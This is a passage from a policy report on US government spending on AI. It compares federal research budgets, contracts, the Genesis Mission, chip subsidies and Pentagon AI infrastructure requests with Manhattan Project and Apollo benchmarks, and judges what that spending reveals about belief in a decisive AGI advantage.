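In a longer version of the model, the countries choose again each round, AGI may or may not arrive, and both earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. In the example where the damage is 10 and speeding up alone gains a country 6, if AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds only if the normal pace earns at least 6 more per round than racing. If the chance is one in ten, an extra 0.67 is enough. Speeding up in this version changes who is likely to win but not how soon AGI arrives, so the model leaves out one of the main worries about racing.

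### Would an early lead last?

The other RAND study, *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), is relevant to q, the chance that the prize exists. Sytsma asked when a temporary lead in AGI would grow by itself until a rival could no longer catch up, a condition he called a decisive economic advantage. It differs from Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage because a country might become vastly richer than its rivals without being able or willing to control them.

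His model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in AI quality, AI use, computing hardware, and, in some versions, other capital. Better AI spreads through the economy faster, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. But knowledge leaks to the follower, and old advantages erode. The lead keeps growing only if the reinforcing effects are stronger than the leakage and erosion.

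Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations in which the leader had a head start of three months to two years. The follower eventually caught up in 20 to 24 per cent of them, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. In 39 to 62 per cent, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. A longer head start widened the gap but barely changed how often the follower caught up.

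These shares are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew the unknown numbers, such as how quickly AGI would spread or improve itself, at random from wide ranges. One of these numbers determines whether a lead in AI quality is self-reinforcing, as in the "intelligence explosion" that Aschenbrenner expected. It ranges from −0.3 to 0.5, and any value above zero makes the lead self-reinforcing. About five-eighths of the simulations therefore assumed an intelligence explosion, and these produced 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps. Only about one in twenty of the other simulations produced such a gap. A reader who doubts that AI will rapidly improve itself should find the results fairly reassuring.

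The model also favours the leader by assuming that AGI can replace human labour perfectly, that companies can deploy it reliably, and that nobody loses control of it. Sytsma found that a decisive advantage remained possible even if AGI was an imperfect substitute for people, though the timing would probably change.

His most useful finding for a government that does believe in the prize is about timing. He tested a policy in which the follower waits until the leader is five times as rich, then tries to cut off its advanced chips and slow its expansion. A strong version of that policy prevented 93 per cent of the hundredfold gaps when there was no intelligence explosion, but only about 12 per cent when there was one, or roughly 25 per cent if the follower acted much earlier. A state that believed in the prize would not wait for proof, because by then its money and controls would achieve much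 less.

Sytsma also assumes that a country might put between 0.3 and 10 per cent of its gross domestic product (GDP) into AI infrastructure each year. The lower figure is close to the current global level of cloud spending, and he compares the higher one to wartime mobilisation. For the United States, the range would be about $90 billion to $3 trillion a year.

### What the Manhattan Project and Apollo cost

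The programmes that advocates of a crash effort mention most often are near the bottom of that range. Stine (2009) compared their costs in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1942–46 | 1960–73 |
| Total cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
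| Total in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Share of federal spending in the peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Share of GDP is the best guide to how much a country was willing to give up. Adjusting only for inflation makes the Manhattan Project look small, because the economy has grown much faster than prices. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) of the research group Epoch AI calculated that 0.4 per cent of American GDP was about $122 billion a year. The $2.8 billion that the administration requested for AI research in fiscal 2026 is a little over 2 per cent of that. Even the $32 billion a year that the National Security Commission on AI proposed would be about a quarter.

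Berg and Ho also give a higher benchmark of $244 billion, or 0.8 per cent of GDP, for all of NASA at the height of the Apollo years, though Stine's numbers imply a share nearer 0.6 per cent. The benchmark for Apollo alone is $122 billion, the same as for the atomic bomb.

These sums are similar in size to those in the models. One year of the Manhattan Project at peak spending costs slightly more than the $100 billion in the threshold example, and the $600 billion that each equal rival spends in the contest would pay for about five such years.

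An early budget would have been a poor guide to how seriously the United States took the atomic bomb. The first estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the final cost was about 15 times as large. Asking Congress would not have helped much either, because in February 1944 its leaders gave the War Department what Stine describes as essentially a "blank check" without knowing what the project was.

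Apollo shows that high spending does not prove that a state expects a decisive advantage. Its goals included American "preeminence in space", and the public feared that the Soviet Union might gain greater control there, but the winner stood to gain no lasting power. At Apollo's peak, the government still devoted as large a share of the economy to it as it had to the atomic bomb.

Stine's report also covers federal energy research, where spending fell far short of the rhetoric. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter said the energy crisis was the greatest challenge of Americans' lifetimes except for preventing war, and called the effort to solve it the "moral equivalent of war". Federal research on energy technology peaked at 0.1 per cent of GDP, a quarter of the Manhattan and Apollo shares. Research was only part of the response to the crisis, but the episode suggests that talk of a national emergency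 is weak evidence of how much a government will spend.

### How large could an AI Manhattan Project be?

Berg and Ho asked what such money would buy. They imagined the US government starting a project that would pool private computing resources and spend a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. They assumed plentiful money and political support, and looked for physical limits.

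They estimated that the project, spending $244 billion a year for three years, could buy enough chips for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure the size of a run. They checked this by projecting Nvidia's sales and assuming the project took over most of the AI chips in the country. That gave the equivalent of about 27 million Nvidia H100s, and a run of around 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their final estimate was a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

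The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought this was feasible, because power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the government could use emergency powers to give the project priority. Building that much capacity would cost about $8 billion, far less than the chips.

They concluded that the project could bring computing growth forward by about two years. If two years is realistic, a five-point gain in the chance of winning looks like a cautious estimate, at least against a rival that doesn't respond. But they warned that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, that the extra demand would raise prices, and that very large runs need a series of smaller trials first, which extra money can't easily speed up. They made this estimate in July 2025, and a project starting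 now would have much less time to reach the same point by the end of 2027.

Little of this spending would have to be new public money, which makes it harder to judge a state's beliefs by its budget. The $244 billion a year was close to what Berg and Ho expected American companies to spend on AI hardware anyway. They estimated that just putting the existing chips under one organisation would bring progress forward by about a year. A government could launch a Manhattan Project for AI mainly by taking control of private data centres, which would be very hard to miss but might hardly show up in its budget.

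That possibility did not exist for the bomb or the Moon landing, where the government had to pay for nearly everything. Stine's comparison with energy research shows other differences that apply to AI. Both projects had a single, clear goal, which Ball also noted about the bomb, and the government was the customer for both. Researchers quoted in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* added that neither project needed large numbers of people and firms to adopt a new technology. AGI might well need that, and on Sytsma's account wide use can make a lead permanent. A state that believed him might spend a good part of its $122 billion getting factories, hospitals and offices to use AI, as would a state that thought AI was merely useful.

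## How much does the US government spend on AI?

The US government's visible spending on AI is roughly $7 billion a year. That is about 6 per cent of the $122 billion a year it would take to match the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy. The $7 billion combines an estimated $4.2 billion of research in fiscal 2025 with contracts that average a little under $3 billion a year. It is a rough figure because some research contracts are probably counted twice and secret programmes are left out.

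The administration wants to spend much more. It asked Congress for $46 billion for military AI infrastructure alone in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Congress had not granted the money by early December, and after the November elections it probably won't.

The main figures come from different budget stages and cover different periods, so adding them all together would be a mistake.

| Item | Sum | Stage | Period |
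|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | $4.2 billion | Enacted (estimate) | Fiscal 2025 |
| Contracts that mention AI | $7.2 billion | Obligated | September 2023 to March 2026 |
| The same contracts | $91.8 billion | Ceiling | Full life of the contracts |
| Genesis Mission | $5 billion | Announced | July 2026 |
| Incentives for chip factories | $39 billion | Enacted | Several years from 2022 |
| Military AI infrastructure | $46 billion | Requested | Fiscal 2027 |

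### Research

The National Science and Technology Council counts federal AI research in two parts. Programmes mainly about AI received $2.24 billion in fiscal 2024 and an estimated $2.36 billion in 2025. Programmes with another main purpose, such as robotics or cybersecurity, included a further $1.67 billion of AI work in 2024 and $1.83 billion in 2025. Together, the two parts total about $3.9 billion for 2024 and $4.2 billion for 2025. The administration proposed cutting the total to $2.8 billion for 2026.

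The council's "actual" figures for 2024 show how much Congress allowed agencies to commit, rather than how much they spent that year. Some of that money will have reached laboratories later, since research grants often pay out over several years.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the largest funder of AI research on this count, with almost $1.3 billion in 2025. The National Science Foundation had about $890 million, the Pentagon about $850 million and the Department of Energy about $650 million. But more than three-quarters of the NIH figure is the agency's rough estimate of the AI work within programmes that are mainly about something else. Among programmes mainly about AI, the Pentagon ranks first with about $750 million and NIH fourth with less than $300 million. On either measure, a good deal of federal AI research is about medicine, farming and other uses that have little to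 do with a race to AGI.

The council writes that federal AI research "intentionally complements industry investments". If the government means this, a small research budget is weak evidence of what it believes about AI, because when companies already spend heavily, a government might sensibly fund only what they neglect. The council's priorities fit that description fairly well. They include public datasets, tests and technical standards, which a single company has little reason to pay for because everyone benefits from them. They also include research on making AI systems easier to interpret and control, and on protecting them from tampering.

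However, the council doesn't divide the money by subject, so it is impossible to tell whether the government spends much on the neglected work that would matter most in a race, such as protecting the weights of American models from foreign spies. The goal of complementing industry also doesn't explain a low total by itself. If companies neglect something that could decide who dominates the world, the government should be willing to pay a lot for it.

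The council counted $11.6 billion of research on computing, networking and software in 2025, including work on wireless networks and medical databases. Even if all of it were AI research, the total would be less than a tenth of the Manhattan Project benchmark, so these accounts cannot contain a crash programme misclassified as other computing research. Any crash programme would have to be in the secret budgets or in what agencies buy.

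### Contracts

*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), a study for Brookings, searched a commercial database for new federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions. It found 1,743 that took effect between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under these contracts, which could eventually be worth $91.8 billion.

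A keyword search both overcounts and undercounts AI spending, and nobody knows whether the errors cancel out. It counts the full value of a $50 million contract to modernise an office's computers if the description mentions an AI assistant. It misses a contract for software that finds ships in satellite photographs if the description uses only the terms "machine learning" or "image analysis". It also misses grants, and it would miss the AI features in ordinary office software that agencies buy in bulk.

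Agencies have committed $7.2 billion to AI contracts that allow them to spend up to $91.8 billion but do not require it. Denford and colleagues found that most of the potential value is in contracts where the agency and the supplier agree on a price for each order, so an agency that places no more orders owes nothing more.

The Defense Department accounts for $90.7 billion, or 98.9 per cent, of the potential value in the study. The researchers describe this as its share of federal AI spending, but it is a share of the spending ceilings. A few very large military agreements could produce that figure even if civilian agencies had a much bigger share of the money committed so far than of the ceilings. The Pentagon is clearly the main customer, but the study does not show that it accounts for almost all the spending.

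Growth has been very fast on either measure. The previous round of the study covered contracts from January 2022 to September 2023 and reported $675 million in obligations. Adjusted for the longer period in the new round, the yearly rate rose about sevenfold. Some of that rise may come from labeling, since suppliers and officials had more reason to write "AI" in a description after ChatGPT became popular, but labeling is unlikely to explain all of it.

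Of the companies involved, 87 per cent have only one or two of these contracts, and the researchers concluded that the government was "still in the experimental phase". That is consistent with a large organisation working out what AI is good for. A state that expected the first AGI to determine the global balance of power might buy the same things, but it would also have to take other steps.

### The Genesis Mission

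The Genesis Mission is the closest the US government has come to explicitly declaring a Manhattan Project for AI. President Trump's executive order of November 2025 called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directed the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform, train AI models on the data, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. An executive order cannot provide money, so the mission had to start with funds Congress had already approved.

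The 2025 reconciliation law gave the Department of Energy $150 million for AI models for science and $115 million for using AI in its nuclear security work, which includes maintaining the country's nuclear weapons. Together they come to only about 0.2 per cent of the $122 billion benchmark. In July 2026 the government announced a much larger sum, $5 billion for 278 projects. An announcement is weaker evidence of spending than an obligation, and the annual cost depends on how many years the projects last.

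The mission aims to use AI in science. The order lists manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors as its priority fields and does not mention AGI. Success would mean better batteries or a working fusion reactor, not an AI that could do any office job. The department's later awards for "Super Intelligence for science" were similarly practical.

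There is still a case for connecting the Genesis Mission to decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner expected the winner's advantage to come from AI that speeds up the rest of science, which is the mission's goal. The $150 million in the reconciliation law was also partly for early work on self-improving scientific models, an idea close to the feedback loop in his argument. If such a model worked well enough, its makers might gain a large lead without aiming at AGI.

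The way the government has divided the money suggests more modest hopes. Projects receive an average of $18 million, which is generous for a research grant, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that training GPT-4, a model from 2023, cost more than $100 million. The Genesis Mission also has hundreds of goals, most of which would be worth pursuing whoever built AGI first, whereas the Manhattan Project pursued a single goal in several expensive ways.

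### Should chip subsidies count?

The total depends heavily on whether semiconductor subsidies count as AI spending. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion for semiconductors, including $39 billion to persuade companies to build or expand factories in the United States. Spread evenly over five years, the factory money alone would add $7.8 billion a year, more than doubling the government's visible AI spending.

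The best reason to count chip subsidies as AI spending is the risk of a war over Taiwan. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's AI processors, and a war could cut American developers off from them. The government awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion towards factories in Arizona. A state that wanted to be sure of reaching AGI first would probably fund factories like these.

But Congress passed the law in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out and after a chip shortage had stopped production lines at car factories. Its supporters talked about jobs, cars and weapons as well as computing. Some of the money went to makers of older kinds of chips, which AI data centres hardly use. The whole sum is therefore much too high as a measure of AI spending, though some of it probably counts. The strongest case is for including the award to TSMC.

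The form of the support has changed too. In August 2025 the government agreed to take a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants that it had awarded but not yet paid. It may recover that money by selling the shares. Chipmakers can also claim a tax credit for building factories, and in 2025 Congress raised it from 25 to 35 per cent of the investment. The credit has no overall limit, and a list of AI grants and contracts would omit it because its cost is uncollected tax.

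### The $46 billion request

The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027 comes closer to looking like a crash programme than any of the spending discussed so far. It sought $1.45 trillion, of which $1.1 trillion was discretionary funding and $350 billion was mandatory. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion of the mandatory funding under "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy".

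| Item | Requested |
|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $46.0 billion |
| AI-Enabled Deterrence | $2.4 billion |
| AI "Pace Setting Projects" | $0.5 billion |

Press reports gave a much smaller figure for the infrastructure, $4.2 billion. Defence Blog, a military news site, took this number from the list of procurement requests, and MeriTalk also placed it in the procurement budget. The other $41.8 billion is probably in other accounts, mainly research and development, which was the largest account in the department's mandatory request for programmes that serve all the armed services.

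*Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports a third figure, a $29.5 billion request for an "AI Arsenal" of secure data centres and supercomputers. A Pentagon official said the plan would pay for government-owned infrastructure and "maximize federal buying power", nearly the same words that the department uses about the $46 billion. The AI Arsenal is therefore probably part of the larger request, in which case adding the two figures would count the same computers twice.

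The department says it would use the money to replace scattered groups of processors that its offices had bought separately. The money would pay for computing centres in the United States and abroad, some next to regional military headquarters, and for portable systems in containers that troops could take into the field. It would also support a "strategic training core", which suggests the Pentagon wants to train models as well as run them.

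The request is about 11 times the federal government's entire AI research budget for 2025 and 38 per cent of the Manhattan Project benchmark. The department says it wants to build "enduring strategic advantage". Someone who believed that AI confers decisive advantage could reasonably see the request as a first step toward a government AGI project, which would need, among other things, a large computing base under military control.

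The department says it wants the infrastructure because buying processors in small batches is wasteful and because it expects its offices to need more computing for "accelerating mission demands". A military that used AI only to plan repairs, read intelligence reports and find targets would still want secure data centres. The department's description of the infrastructure doesn't mention AGI or any plan to build a frontier model. The details of the $2.4 billion for AI-Enabled Deterrence are classified, so that item could have a more ambitious aim, but it is far too small for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

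Other parts of the request may include some AI spending. The department wanted $1 billion for an investment fund that could buy into AI hardware, mines, energy, factories and much else. It also wanted $20 billion to cover the expected cost to the government, including defaults, of loans made by its Office of Strategic Capital, which can lend up to $200 billion. Counting the full $200 billion as AI spending would overstate the total, because borrowers have to repay the loans and most of the money may go to other industries.

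### Are drones AI spending?

The drone request is even larger than the one for AI infrastructure, and it is easy to mistake for an investment in advanced AI. Most of it is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Pentagon set up in 2025. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the group's funding would rise from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the group replaces Replicator, an earlier effort to get cheap drones to the armed forces quickly.

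Part of the increase is work that other offices used to pay for. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brought "all unmanned efforts" together for the first time, including training and maintenance. The earlier $225.9 million cannot have covered all of that. The department also calls the $53.6 billion a "multi-year investment", so comparing it with a single year's budget further exaggerates the increase.

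Little of the money was for the kind of AI this report is about. The department wanted $16.9 billion to buy drones and other unmanned vehicles and encourage manufacturers to expand, $14.4 billion to defend bases and other sites against enemy drones, and $13.5 billion for a supply network of leased sites and shipping containers. People and training would take $4.3 billion. Only $4.5 billion, about 8 per cent of the total, was for the software and control systems that let unmanned vehicles work together.

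That software uses AI, and it may be very important in war. But a program that keeps a swarm of drones in formation does not need to write legal contracts or do scientific research, and improving it would not obviously bring AGI closer. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists another $20.6 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, including an unmanned aircraft that refuels fighters. Together with the drone money, this comes to over $74 billion, none of which should be included in a comparison with the cost of racing to AGI.

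The drone request shows that the government can ask for tens of billions when it thinks a technology has changed warfare. Officials could point to Ukraine, where both sides were already using drones in huge numbers. AGI has no such battlefield record, which may be one reason the government has never made a comparable request for it.

### Money that depends on one bill

All $102.5 billion for drones and AI was mandatory funding, so it depended on Congress passing another reconciliation bill. The Congressional Research Service noted that the administration's defence request had assumed such a bill for the second year in a row. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said the department used mandatory money for one-time increases.

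The president's party can pass a defence bill of this kind without the other party's votes only if it controls both chambers of Congress and keeps almost all its members together. In June 2026, Republicans still controlled both chambers, but Senate appropriators doubted that another such bill would pass (Novelly, 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*).

Even if the bill had passed, it would have funded lasting programmes with one-time money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives several reasons why this is a poor approach. A continuing resolution extends annual appropriations but not reconciliation funding. Companies are less willing to build factories for a customer whose budget may disappear. The Pentagon has also been slow to commit the money, and had obligated only half of the 2025 reconciliation law's defence funding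 almost a year after Congress passed it.

These objections apply strongly to AI infrastructure. A data centre needs electricity and staff every year, and its processors go out of date quickly. A single payment could build the centre, but the Pentagon would soon need to find money in its regular budget to run it and replace the processors.

The administration may have thought AI infrastructure was important even though it left the whole request out of the safer $1.1 trillion. It also put $43.4 billion for missiles and other munitions in the mandatory part, at a time when a war with Iran had made shortages of them obvious. Officials may have expected Congress to feel obliged to fund anything essential that was left out of the $1.1 trillion.

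### What the Senate committee rescued

In November 2026, the Republican leaders of the Senate Appropriations Committee produced a draft bill that kept annual defence funding at almost $1.1 trillion. That total included nearly $69 billion of what the administration had requested as mandatory money. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* shows which of those requests they chose to fund.

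| Programme | Mandatory request | Amount in the Senate draft's annual funding |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term munitions contracts | $43.4 billion | $40.6 billion |
| Golden Dome missile defence | $17.1 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Drones and defences against them | $53.6 billion | $5 billion in additional funding |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $46.0 billion | At most about $13 billion |

Munitions, Golden Dome and F-35 fighters account for about $56 billion of the $69 billion that the committee moved, which leaves at most about $13 billion for AI infrastructure. The drone money probably comes out of that remainder too, which would lower the maximum. Even if all $13 billion went to AI infrastructure, the draft would provide less than a third of what the Pentagon requested.

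The committee had to fit every item within a fixed total, so its choices are better evidence of its priorities than its general praise for new technology. It kept more than nine-tenths of the munitions money and about a tenth of the money for drones. Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, reported that the committee thought depending on reconciliation "threatens" even the president's missile shield, which got a little over half of the money requested for it.

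That ranking has ordinary explanations. The armed forces knew which missiles they needed and which factories could make them. Sovereign AI Infrastructure had received no money in fiscal 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog, so the committee had no results to judge it by. Legislators who expected AGI to decide the balance of power within a few years would have had reason to risk funding it anyway, but the committee was evidently more worried about running out of missiles.

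The committee had prepared the draft for a meeting where members could still change it. The full Senate and the House would also have to agree before it could become law.

### After the midterms

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won solid majorities in both chambers of Congress. Political Wire's *Trump's Defense Budget to Be Blocked by Democrats* (2026) quoted a Bloomberg report that Democrats were signalling they would block the requested defence budget of about $1.5 trillion. Demarest and Novelly (2026), in *Key Pentagon priorities in peril after Democratic sweep*, called reconciliation "a long shot" in the few months before the new Congress began and impossible afterwards. Republicans would then lack the votes to pass such a bill alone.

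The new majority may also want to cut the part of the budget that does not depend on reconciliation. *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026) reported that the likely next chair of the House Armed Services Committee was talking about a $1 trillion limit. The Senate draft already exceeds that, so any extra money for AI would have to compete with ships, aircraft and soldiers' pay. The Pentagon's new command for autonomous warfare could collapse for lack of funds, according to *Cancellations, investigations, and even impeachment could be ahead under Democratic Congress* (Myers, 2026).

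Democrats disliked the size of the whole budget and the war in Iran, and AI infrastructure was only about 3 per cent of the total, so those who opposed the request did not necessarily oppose military AI. The request's likely failure is therefore weak evidence of what they think AGI would do. The administration could not, or would not, separate the AI money from a much larger political fight.

Todd Harrison, a defence budget expert at the American Enterprise Institute, told Demarest and Novelly that he expected a continuing resolution to fund the Pentagon into 2027. Such a resolution would largely repeat the previous year's funding, which was zero for Sovereign AI Infrastructure. The Pentagon could still pay for some computing from its existing accounts, but a $46 billion programme would have to wait for a new law.

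## Why did the White House propose science cuts while calling for AI dominance?

The White House proposed cutting the National Science Foundation (NSF) by more than half in the same budget in which it requested $46 billion for military AI infrastructure. A year earlier, it had proposed a similar cut, along with a cut of about a third in federal AI research. The best explanation is that officials wanted to shrink science agencies and give universities less money, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, and did not think that winning the AI race depended on funding either one. Congress rejected most of the cuts for 2026 and had not settled the 2027 budget by early December.

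### A third less for AI research

According to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025), the administration planned to keep AI and quantum funding for fiscal 2026 at the previous year's level, but the National Science and Technology Council's count of agency requests looks quite different.

| AI research, in millions of dollars | 2025 estimate | 2026 request | Change |
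|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 1,265 | 748 | −41% |
| NSF | 890 | 517 | −42% |
| Department of Energy | 646 | 531 | −18% |
| DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | 324 | 242 | −25% |
| Rest of the Pentagon | 531 | 394 | −26% |
| All agencies | 4,191 | 2,823 | −33% |

The White House proposed cutting AI research by about the same proportion as computing research overall. AI made up 36 per cent of computing research funding in 2025 and 36 per cent of the much smaller request for 2026. Programmes mainly about AI had some protection. They would have lost 22 per cent of their funding, compared with 46 per cent for AI work inside other programmes.

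DARPA's cut may have reflected a change in how it supports AI. The agency requested 37 per cent more for electronics, enough to increase its total funding for computing research, and better chips also help AI.

The council attributed the drops partly to a search for savings and partly to the usual gap between requests and later spending, so the table makes the cuts look somewhat larger than they are. But the administration wanted to cut NSF's whole budget by more than half, so most of the agency's drop was probably intentional.

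### How NSF's AI budget rose and fell at once

NSF requested $655 million for its 2026 AI spending, 3 per cent more than the $636 million it spent in 2024, according to its document *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

| NSF spending on AI, in millions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF's own count | 636 | about 960 | 655 |
| Interagency count | 825 | 890 | 517 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of base year. NSF had no 2025 figure when it published its 2026 request, so it compared 2026 with 2024. Zhang (2026), in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF*, reported that the agency's 2027 request for AI, also $655 million, was 32 per cent below the 2025 level, which implies about $960 million in 2025. Both counts therefore show a steep fall from 2025, and NSF's AI budget looks safe only when compared with 2024.

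The base year can't explain everything, because the interagency count also falls by 37 per cent from 2024 to 2026. The two counts cover different work. The interagency count is limited to computing research but includes the AI parts of broader computing programmes, which NSF planned to cut from $275 million to $105 million. NSF's own count includes AI in every science it funds. NSF planned to spend 17 per cent less on AI in its computer science directorate, but to raise AI spending in biology from $20 million to $50 million and in the earth sciences from $2 million to $24 million. The interagency count probably omits much of the AI spending in biology and the earth sciences.

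NSF also warns that its AI figure may overlap with other topics, so a grant for using AI to design proteins could count as both AI and biotechnology. An agency can raise such a total partly by relabeling existing work. Even if all the new biology spending was real, the 2026 plan moved money away from improving AI and towards using it.

### What the 2027 request protected

For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $3.96 billion for NSF, 54.7 per cent less than Congress had provided for 2026. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) attributes the choices to "a constrained fiscal environment" and names AI as a "Frontier Initiative", one of the fields with the highest strategic importance. AI did receive some priority, as its share of the agency's budget would have risen from roughly 11 per cent in 2025 to about 17 per cent. But the administration also wanted $900 million for an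 Antarctic icebreaker, more than NSF's entire AI line. Although the ship is a single purchase that would last for decades, the administration evidently could find extra money for the science projects it wanted.

The proposed cut to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards, was almost as large, at 53.8 per cent, from $1.85 billion to $854 million. About two-thirds of it came from ending one-time projects that members of Congress had added, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a hearing that July. Without those projects, the cut was about 28 per cent. The administration also wanted to close a $175 million network that advises small manufacturers.

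NIST's AI work was one of the few areas of the agency that would have received more money, with its budget rising from $56 million to $73 million. Most of the increase was for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests American and foreign models for their capabilities and national security risks. CAISI's budget would have risen by $16 million to $27 million, and NIST planned 34 new jobs for its AI work. A government that expected a small lead in AI to become permanent would badly want to know how close its rivals were. Testing their models is a very cheap way to find out, since CAISI's proposed budget was only about a quarter of what OpenAI spent on training GPT-4.

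The White House's proposal would have cut funding for quantum research at NIST by $28 million, almost a third, although a budget document quoted by Scientific American promised to maintain research in both AI and quantum technology.

Like the Pentagon, the Department of Energy put computing power ahead of the people who might use it for research, but on a larger scale. It asked for $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers within its Office of Science, while the administration proposed cutting the office's overall budget by $1.1 billion.

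### What Congress did with the requests

President Trump signed the 2026 science funding law on 23 January (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026). The law gave NSF more than twice what he had requested.

| In billions of dollars | 2026 request | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House committee bill | 2027 Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 3.9 | 8.75 | 3.96 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
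| NIST | 0.83 | 1.85 | 0.85 | About 1.0 | 1.1 |

The House committee approved its 2027 spending bill by 32 votes to 28 in May (O'Toole, *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Spending Bill With NSF Cut*). Republicans on the committee talked about staying ahead of China while supporting a 20 per cent cut to NSF (McKenzie, 2026, *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump*). The Republican leaders of the Senate committee wanted a slight increase instead, and their *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* justified research at both agencies partly by the need to compete in AI and quantum technology.

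Neither chamber had passed a final 2027 science budget by 8 December. That day, House leaders from both parties introduced a stopgap bill to replace the one due to expire on 11 December. Smith (2026) reported in *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027* that it would keep most agencies, including the science agencies, at about their current funding until March. Senate leaders wanted to attach other major bills, so the two chambers still had to agree on a text. If the House version passes, the new Congress that meets in January will decide what NSF receives for the rest of the year.

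Congress was defending existing research rather than starting a crash programme. The CHIPS and Science Act authorised $18.9 billion for NSF in 2027, and even the Senate draft would provide less than half of that.

Researchers also don't always get the money that Congress has approved. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, writes that legislators at the July hearing asked about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, cited reports that the administration was diverting up to 30 per cent of each research directorate's funds to its own priorities, and called this illegal. If the reports are right, the White House may have made some of its proposed cuts to ordinary research without Congress's consent.

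### How cuts to general science could slow AI

Under the 2027 request, NSF expected to fund 7 per cent of proposals for competitive awards, down from 18 per cent. It planned to make 2,900 of these awards, down from 7,400 in 2025, a fall of more than 60 per cent. The average research grant would have been 14 per cent larger, which would have offset only a little of that fall. NSF was already turning down good proposals in 2021, when its director told Congress that it could pay for only about half of those that deserved funding.

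Many of the lost grants would have funded work not labelled AI. Zhang reported cuts of 67 per cent to mathematics and the physical sciences and 63 per cent to computer science. A researcher looking for a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers may never mention AI in a grant application, but training a model consists largely of such multiplication. A faster method could save a company many times the cost of the grant.

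The cuts would also affect training. The administration wanted to reduce NSF's main graduate fellowship programme by 43 per cent, and doctoral admissions already show signs of decline. *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Hearing on OSTP's FY2027 Research Priorities* (Lofgren, 2026) cites university figures showing that major research universities accepted 15 per cent fewer doctoral applicants for autumn 2026 than a year before. Admissions fell by 17 per cent among international students and 13 per cent among Americans. Since Congress had kept NSF's budget almost level, the proposed cuts cannot have caused this directly. Departments may have been reacting to delayed grants and the fear of worse to come, though Lofgren's figures don't separate those causes from changes in immigration policy or other factors.

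The cuts would take years to affect companies. A doctorate usually takes at least five years, so a smaller intake in 2026 means fewer new researchers from about 2031. Ideas can take even longer to have an effect. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton developed much of modern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, at the University of Massachusetts in the 1980s. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that made the method famous, beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. This is one very successful case, and other ideas have reached products much faster. Still, a grant that NSF refused in 2027 seems unlikely to decide a race that ended in 2028.

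### The administration's defence

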